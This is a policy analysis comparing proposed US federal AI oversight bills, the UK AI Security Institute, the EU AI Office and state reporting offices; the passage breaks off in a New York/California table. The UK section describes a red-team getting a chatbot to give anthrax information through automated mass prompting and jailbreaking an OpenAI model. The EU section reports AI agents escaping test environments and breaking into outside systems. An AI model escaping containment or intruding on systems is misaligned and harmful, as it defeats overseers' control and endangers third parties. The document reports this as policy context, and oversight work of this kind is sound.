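An independent verification organisation would need a licence from the under secretary. It would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no standard method for weighing benefits such as faster medical research against risks such as a small chance of a pandemic. The organisation's judgements would therefore depend heavily on the methods that the under secretary approved when granting licences.

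The auditor would report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to fix any problems, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether the plan was enough. If the auditor decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary for a possible emergency order.

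Developers would choose their own auditors, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest. It would also require the under secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the developer. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few companies might agree to do the work without this protection, but it leaves losing the licence as an auditor's main risk. The under secretary would need enough skilled staff to make that a real threat.

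Compulsory assessments could also start late. A very large developer would have a year to hire an auditor after the under secretary first licensed one with room for a new client. The rules for granting licences could take 180 days to write, so the first assessment might begin more than 18 months after enactment. If no qualified auditor applied, the duty to hire one would never begin. Under the bill, GAO would report every year on the market for auditors.

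Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that private testers can replace the government because, he argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, they lack the capacity and security clearances. His objection is strongest for nuclear and biological weapons, where the most important test questions are often secret. It matters less for checking whether a company has followed its own procedures.

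### Preemption: from a ceiling to a floor

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, has caused more conflict than the design of the office. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models, with the block lasting three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

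The July bill covered fewer subjects but had no expiry date. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The sponsors evidently meant to displace some existing laws too, although the word "new" could suggest that those would survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

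The bill could also have left a gap in oversight. It did not delay preemption, so states would have had to stop enforcing the affected laws as soon as it passed. Large developers would then have had a year to publish a federal safety framework, and the under secretary would have had 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. A state office could therefore have stopped receiving reports before a federal office was ready to receive them.

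Trahan's November outline would turn the federal rules from a ceiling into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. For example, a state could keep a rule requiring incident reports within 24 hours alongside the federal limit of 72 hours, but it could not let developers wait 15 days.

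Other comparisons would be harder, for example if a state demanded faster reports but from fewer companies. Without a clear test in the statute, the courts would probably decide case by case whether such a law was more protective.

Technology companies want a single national rulebook because differing state laws raise their costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act would affect only the few companies that train the largest models, so preempting frontier safety laws alone should save much less.

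A floor would protect against a weak federal office, because states with stronger laws could continue to enforce them if the office lacked staff or a president told it to do nothing. The July bill offered states a smaller role. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

### Which department should host the office

Four of the five bills would place the office in the Commerce Department. Commerce has the testing agreements with developers, the government's measurement experts and the bureau that controls exports, so an office there could start work fastest. But Commerce also exists to promote economic growth, and its secretary might hesitate to suspend a profitable American product. It is also reasonable to worry that the department would suspend products too readily, because in June 2026 it took two models off the market without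 publishing its order.

H.R. 9363 allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency, though only one within the Commerce Department. The secretary has an interest in keeping the centre in the department.

Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department makes the most sense for weapons risks. Its laboratories already have powerful computers and staff with nuclear clearances, but they have less experience with consumer products. Congress would have to decide whether to put the testers inside the department's semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

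The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has the NSA's hackers and intelligence. It is also a major AI customer, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how its interests as a buyer could conflict with the role of a neutral regulator. Companies and foreign governments might be less willing to share information with a military tester.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November, would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review models before release. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The bill would use the NSA's experts without moving them to another agency, which avoids a merger. However, a short-staffed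 NSA might miss deadlines, allowing developers to release models before their reviews were finished.

Some lawmakers have also discussed the State Department. It would be a natural place to negotiate testing agreements with allies, but it has few of the technical staff needed to run the tests. The June draft gave the department a smaller role, requiring CAISI to consult it on international work.

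An independent agency would have no older mission to compete with AI safety. Congress could give its head a fixed term, but whether that prevented dismissal would depend on how far the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials. The agency would also need its own lawyers, secure buildings and recruiters before it could do much testing. None of the five bills would create such an agency, probably because it would cost more and start more slowly.

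The Commerce Department is the most practical home for a small testing office that must begin quickly. The case for Commerce is weaker if the office can also block models, because its head would then need more protection from the secretary than any of the 2026 House texts introduced or released by July provides.

### The dispute over an AI committee

The splitting of the June draft into two bills is the best argument for a new congressional committee on AI. Obernolte and Trahan might not have had to separate the testing centre from the regulator if one committee could have considered the whole draft. The reports required by the two bills would also go to different House committees, so neither committee would see all of the government's work on frontier AI.

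Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat due to become House speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some of the members due to lead existing committees opposed a new committee because they did not want to lose control of AI matters to it.

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee with the House. He lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports the committee. The proposal could still succeed, but having a supporter as leader would have improved its chances.

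The committee leaders have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they also have a good argument. The Energy and Commerce Committee knows how to write consumer protection law, and the Science Committee knows NIST. A new committee would need time to build the same expertise. If the older committees kept their powers, the head of an AI office would have to answer to one more committee, as the leaders of Homeland Security did after 2002.

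The new committee's effect would depend largely on whether it could write legislation. Select and joint committees often can only investigate and recommend. The House committee on competition with China, for example, holds hearings and publishes reports but cannot send its own bills to the floor. An AI committee of that kind could question an office's head and collect its findings in one place, but the June draft would still have gone to eight committees.

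House members have formed the bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after AI incidents. Because a caucus is an informal association, it takes no jurisdiction from any committee, but it also cannot summon witnesses or approve a budget.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

By mid-September, none of the 11 bills from the June draft had reached the House floor. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that the pieces might be combined into a single bill for a December vote. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan might go ahead with the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte because he had not agreed to her changes. She had published the outline but not the full text.

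The Senate had made less progress. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that the Commerce Committee put off work on its AI bills in late July because senators could not agree on a package. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

Other members are preparing for the next Congress. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act.

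Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and restart the committee process. Congress could create an AI office before then through the annual defence authorisation act, as it did with NNSA, but the main AI proposals for this year's act concern chip exports to China.

The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need some Republican support as well as President Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes possible openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. Trahan's floor on state laws will probably make her bill easier to pass in the House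 but make it harder to win Republican votes in the Senate.

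## The UK AI Security Institute: money and access without legal powers

Britain set up its own testing office, the UK AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Like CAISI, it still has no statute. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, but it has several times CAISI's funding, and ministers let it publish its findings.

### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with an initial £100 million. That November, while hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the team into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, warned that people could use advanced AI to undermine public safety or threaten international security.

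The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the new remit. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. As with CAISI, the executive created the office, renamed it and adjusted its mission without a vote in the legislature.

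### Money and staff

The institute has £360 million of government backing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express. That is probably a total for about six years, because the comparison with CAISI in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) implies roughly £60 million a year.

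The institute may get more money. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't divide the sum between these purposes, so the institute's share could be small. British spending reviews usually set departments' budgets several years ahead, which makes hiring easier to plan than under CAISI's yearly appropriation.

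The technical team had just over 30 researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to AI minister Narayan's (2026) statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

Special pay has helped the institute recruit. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered senior researchers up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half of it a technical allowance on top of a civil service salary. AI companies pay much more, but in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) still credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government, and point to the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent specialist recruitment.

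### Testing models by agreement

Developers give the institute early access to models under voluntary agreements. Its red team, a group that simulates attacks, tries to get past each model's safeguards. In one session, the team asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team reports such problems to the companies, which try to fix them and report back.

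By November 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to a minister in the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The institute also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June. In a Lords debate that month, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer complained that the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including how to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before the release, but the institute had no power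 to require this.

The institute's access also depends on the US government. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. In a letter that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

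The institute regained access after 17 days, following talks between British ministers, the developers and the US government. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

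### Influence without enforcement

Developers cite the institute's findings in their safety documents, including those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Publishing a finding gives a company some reason to deal with it, because customers and competitors can read it. Other testers use Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, which saves them from building their own and makes results from different countries easier to compare.

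The institute's closest technical partner within government is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Some of the institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies. The two bodies published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI, and the government worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators about the risks from Mythos. The two bodies are also helping to plan the government's response to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Through the NCSC, the institute's test results can reach the people who defend hospitals and banks even if the developer does nothing.

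The institute's staff have had unusually direct access to prime ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in 2025. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, is now one of its two directors.

In late November 2026, AI Security Institute directors de Zoete and Burnikell warned Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that AI systems could soon improve themselves without human involvement. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) became public on 30 November at Burnham's request. It described current safety techniques as having "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter's conclusion to a committee of MPs the same day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

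Other events besides the letter also influenced him. Two days earlier, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack apparently aided by AI had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Still, for part of the same year, CAISI had been under orders not to publish its assessments. The British institute's better treatment depends on ministers' goodwill, because no law requires a prime minister to read its findings or let it publish them.

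### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 22 July 2026 Burnham broke up the institute's parent department and created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet sets out where the work went:

| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector, and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| A new AI Taskforce | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
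| Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Support for science and new technology companies | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, would chair the taskforce and report directly to Burnham. Narayan leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo. It is unclear who would prevail if Vallance and Narayan disagreed, though both can take a dispute to the prime minister.

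Responsibility for the institute moved, but neither announcement merged it into the taskforce. Responsibility went to the Cabinet Office according to the fact sheet, and to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet according to the later announcement. The two overlap because the new office includes the Cabinet Office's core functions. By October the Cabinet Office was issuing Narayan's statements about the institute. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the old department, but that was probably out of date. The transfer needed no legislation because the institute has no statutory duties.

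The move brought the testers closer to the prime minister, but also to officials whose main job is to spread the use of AI. The government modelled the taskforce on the group that obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and told it to transform public services and increase economic growth. Officials who want hospitals to adopt a model quickly may not welcome a report that its safeguards are weak. Critics of CAISI's place in the Commerce Department have a similar worry.

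The reorganisation also separated the institute from the most relevant legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which peers have tried to use to give the institute legal powers, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### The promise of a statute

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Its government then told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the purpose as strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute could prevent a minister from closing the institute, but it would not oblige companies to do anything.

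Ministers soon became less definite. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the reply was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

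Members of the House of Lords then tried to add the institute to the cyber bill. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains three examples from August:

- Lord Tarassenko proposed making digital service providers follow the institute's guidance when they rely on AI products.
- Baroness Kidron proposed letting the institute or the data protection regulator bring small digital companies under the bill if they posed an outsized risk.
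- Baroness Harding proposed letting either body request progress reports after a cyber incident.

These powers were modest and applied mostly to companies that use AI. None would have let the institute demand a model from Anthropic or OpenAI before release.

In October the government tabled its own amendment. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. The amendment's effect will depend largely on regulations that ministers will write after consulting industry. It could eventually provide a legal route to testing models, but it does not fulfil the promise to give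 the institute a statute.

By early December 2026 that promise was still unfulfilled, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was arguing against a law that would force developers to submit to tests.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, wants the institute to become an independent regulator. Its proposal, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, argues that company commitments are too weak for a technology that many experts, and some of the companies' own chief executives, consider an extinction risk. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

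- Developers would need a training licence for any model that uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main US bills.
- Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second.
- Companies building applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval if they did not significantly increase its abilities.

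A board could order a model to be shut down, and some kinds of AI would be illegal, including systems that improve other AI systems. Giving these powers to the institute would let the people who found a danger act on it at once, which CAISI's testers could not do in June 2026.

Some details of ControlAI's plan look unworkable. A data centre running at the threshold for a compute licence would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model. The ban on AI that improves other AI would apply to the leading developers, who increasingly use their models to build the next ones. ControlAI also presents its plan as something the government had already promised, but ministers had promised a statutory body, not a licensing authority.

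The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* instead recommends making the institute independent of ministers but keeping it out of regulation, because enforcement powers would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. A developer that expects a fine or a ban has reason to give testers only what the law requires. A statute can compel access to a model, but it can't as easily compel engineers to explain the model's weaknesses candidly or spend a week helping testers break it.

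In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a compromise in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. It recommended a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* report. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

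Separating the institute from the regulator would only partly protect the institute's relations with developers. If its evidence informed a decision to block a model, the developer would have much the same reason to be guarded as if the institute had made the decision itself. A ban on using the testers' evidence for regulation, like the one in H.R. 9363, would protect cooperation but deprive the regulator of that evidence.

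Reynolds's objection applies to any British law on the subject, whoever enforces it. He argued in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that compulsory tests could leave Britain without access to frontier models, most of which come from the United States and China. Developers could respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. The law would also have limited effect on a model like the original Mythos, which Anthropic neither built in Britain nor offered to the public there.

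The events of September weaken his argument, because Britain's access was in doubt for 17 days even though it had no such law. A request from the White House caused the doubt, and British legislation would not have overridden it. A legal duty to allow tests would be more useful against a company that wanted to sell a model in Britain but refused to let it be tested. The leading developers have mostly cooperated so far, so Britain has had little chance to find out how much access the institute would keep if testing were compulsory.

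## The European AI Office: enforcement powers inside the European Commission

The European AI Office can demand access to a model's weights, order a developer to withdraw the model from the EU market and prepare fines that could reach billions of euros. The UK institute has none of these powers. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements and promotes its technology industry.

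### An office without a separate legal identity

The Commission created the office itself, before the EU's legislators had adopted the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) explains that negotiators had reached a political agreement on the act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted to start preparing at once. It put the office in its existing department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, under that department's annual management plan.

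The office's powers over companies come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Article 88*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so any power the act gives to "the AI Office" legally belongs to the Commission.

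The AI Office is part of the Commission, whereas an independent agency would normally have its own budget and a head whom the Commission could not overrule. The 2024 decision has no rules on how the Commission chooses the office's head, how long that person serves or what qualifications they need. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, is the politician responsible for the office. The office advises her on AI, as a policy unit would, but it also carries out investigations that can end in binding orders.

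The AI Act protects the supervision of AI models better than it protects the AI Office itself. The Commission could probably move the office to another department by amending its own decision, or give it fewer staff, but it could not stop supervising AI models unless the EU's legislators changed the act. CAISI has no equivalent protection.

### From a request for information to a recall

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or attack. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of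 control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A guide to the act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets out the enforcement powers:

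1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the developer's information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
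4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose a fine without going through all the steps first. It can fine a developer for breaching its duties under the act, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, refusing access for an evaluation, or disobeying an order. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €400 million could be fined up to €15 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

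*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how the evaluators test its model.

The same regulation lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening a formal case. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the act. Unlike the US FRONTIER Act, the provision sets no time limit for these orders.

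A developer might challenge this emergency power in court. It appears in procedural rules that the Commission wrote, and the guide does not list it among the powers in the act itself. In an ordinary case, the developer would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine.

### The first requests, August to October 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering was optional. Article 91, which covers models, requires developers to answer, although separate rules for AI systems allow a company to decline a "simple" request.

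Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also asked how they complied with copyright law. If Mondaq is right, the figure of more than 30 covers only the second set, and the Commission has not published how many developers received the safety questions. Some news reports give the impression that all 30 or so companies had to explain their safety measures.

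Two incidents that summer made the safety questions more urgent. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office wrote to both companies about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin on 14 October.

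Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these cases. It applies only to developers that place a model on the EU market, and both incidents happened during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her argument is stronger if the developer already sells the model in the EU or later releases it there. If a company uses a model only internally, or sells it only outside the EU, the Commission may have no power over it, even though an escaped agent could attack a European hospital from anywhere.

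On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). But by mid-October it had announced no fine or recall under the model rules. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Until these environments are ready, its right to demand a model's weights may be hard to use.

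### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the articles on enforcement against model developers, so the enforcement powers began on time.

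The omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. For example, the office supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. The omnibus also made the office responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

For these systems, the office received powers that the rules for models do not give it. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also compel cooperation with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. The office may use what it finds to enforce any part of the AI Act, so an inspection of a chatbot could apparently produce evidence about the model underlying it. However, the right of entry applies only within the EU, and most frontier developers do their main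 research in the United States or China.

### How the office shares the work with member states

| Body | Responsibility | Influence over the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, and the AI systems that the omnibus assigned to it | Not applicable |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems in their countries | Can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model |
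| AI Board, which represents the member states | Advice and coordination | The Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion on codes of practice |
| Scientific panel of 60 experts | Technical advice | Can send a formal alert about a dangerous model |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI that EU institutions use | None over models |

Suppose a French company uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that sorts job applications. A French authority supervises the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk tool because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must provide that information. The authority can also ask the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model or order changes.

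Member states kept supervision of several sensitive areas, including most AI for policing, border control and courts. National authorities also supervise AI that helps run critical infrastructure, even if the same company built both the system and its model. If a model caused a fault in a power grid's control system, the AI Office and a national authority would therefore have to investigate different parts of the same incident.

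The scientific panel's alerts are the quickest formal way to bring a danger to the office's attention. If a simple majority of the panel votes for an alert, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel's advantage is that it does not have to wait for a company or a national government to complain.

Companies that build products on someone else's AI model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. Employees and contractors can report problems anonymously through a whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The office's complaints tool for the general public does not cover the rules for AI models.

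### Staff and money

The 2024 decision gave the office no separate budget. Its permanent officials came from the digital department, which had to give up other work or do it with fewer people. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for the office's other staff and its operations.

By July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team 34. The office also helps start-ups and encourages the use of AI, so the total overstates its capacity to supervise frontier models. The two teams combined are smaller than the UK institute's technical staff.

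The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes the expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 people joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people combined. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

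In the omnibus, legislators added a clause requiring that the office receive "adequate resources", without changing the normal budget procedure. The clause provides no money and sets no amount. The office can't pay for more staff with the fines it imposes on makers of AI systems, because these go into the EU's general budget. However, the office can recover the cost of investigating a company that has broken the rules.

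### Trade pressure and enforcement experience

Critics of the office's position in the Commission can point to its founding decision, under which the office must both enforce the AI Act and support the faster development and use of AI, including for the sake of Europe's economic growth. Officials may find it awkward to investigate a European start-up they have just helped. The Commission also wants to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, so US companies might suspect that it will be stricter with them.

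Trade policy could push the Commission the other way. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission's leaders to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

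The Commission fined Google despite the tense relationship with Washington and sent its first AI information requests a month later, which is some evidence that it will act under pressure. But these requests place little burden on a company. Withdrawing a leading American model would disrupt European businesses that rely on it and could start a trade dispute, and the same commissioners would have to weigh those consequences against the danger from the model.

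The main advantage of placing the office inside the Commission was speed. The decision creating the office took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the AI Act did. A new agency would probably have needed its own legislation, premises and recruitment before it could start. The office first used its enforcement powers 22 days after they took effect in August 2026.

The Commission also knows how to investigate large technology companies. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it drew on precedents when it drafted the procedures for AI cases. One of the act's tools closely resembles a competition-law practice in which a company offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. A developer could, for instance, promise to improve a model's safeguards, and the Commission could close the case without a long dispute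 over whether the developer had broken the law.

Christoph compares the office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Act's main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. He also sees an advantage over EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities have enforced unevenly. With a single European enforcer, a developer cannot benefit from one country's regulator being slow or short of money.

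This experience is most useful for legal procedure and less useful for deciding whether a model could design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the platform law had more staff and could draw on years of competition work, while few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The AI Office can hire some of those experts, but it still needs enough specialists of its own to choose the tests and judge the results.

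## New York and California: state offices that receive frontier AI reports

New York and California both require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state, and both use existing agencies to receive the reports. New York set up an office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

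| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | RAISE Act, amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | SB 53, signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| Head | An office that answers to the superintendent of financial services | The director of Cal OES; the law creates no separate AI office |
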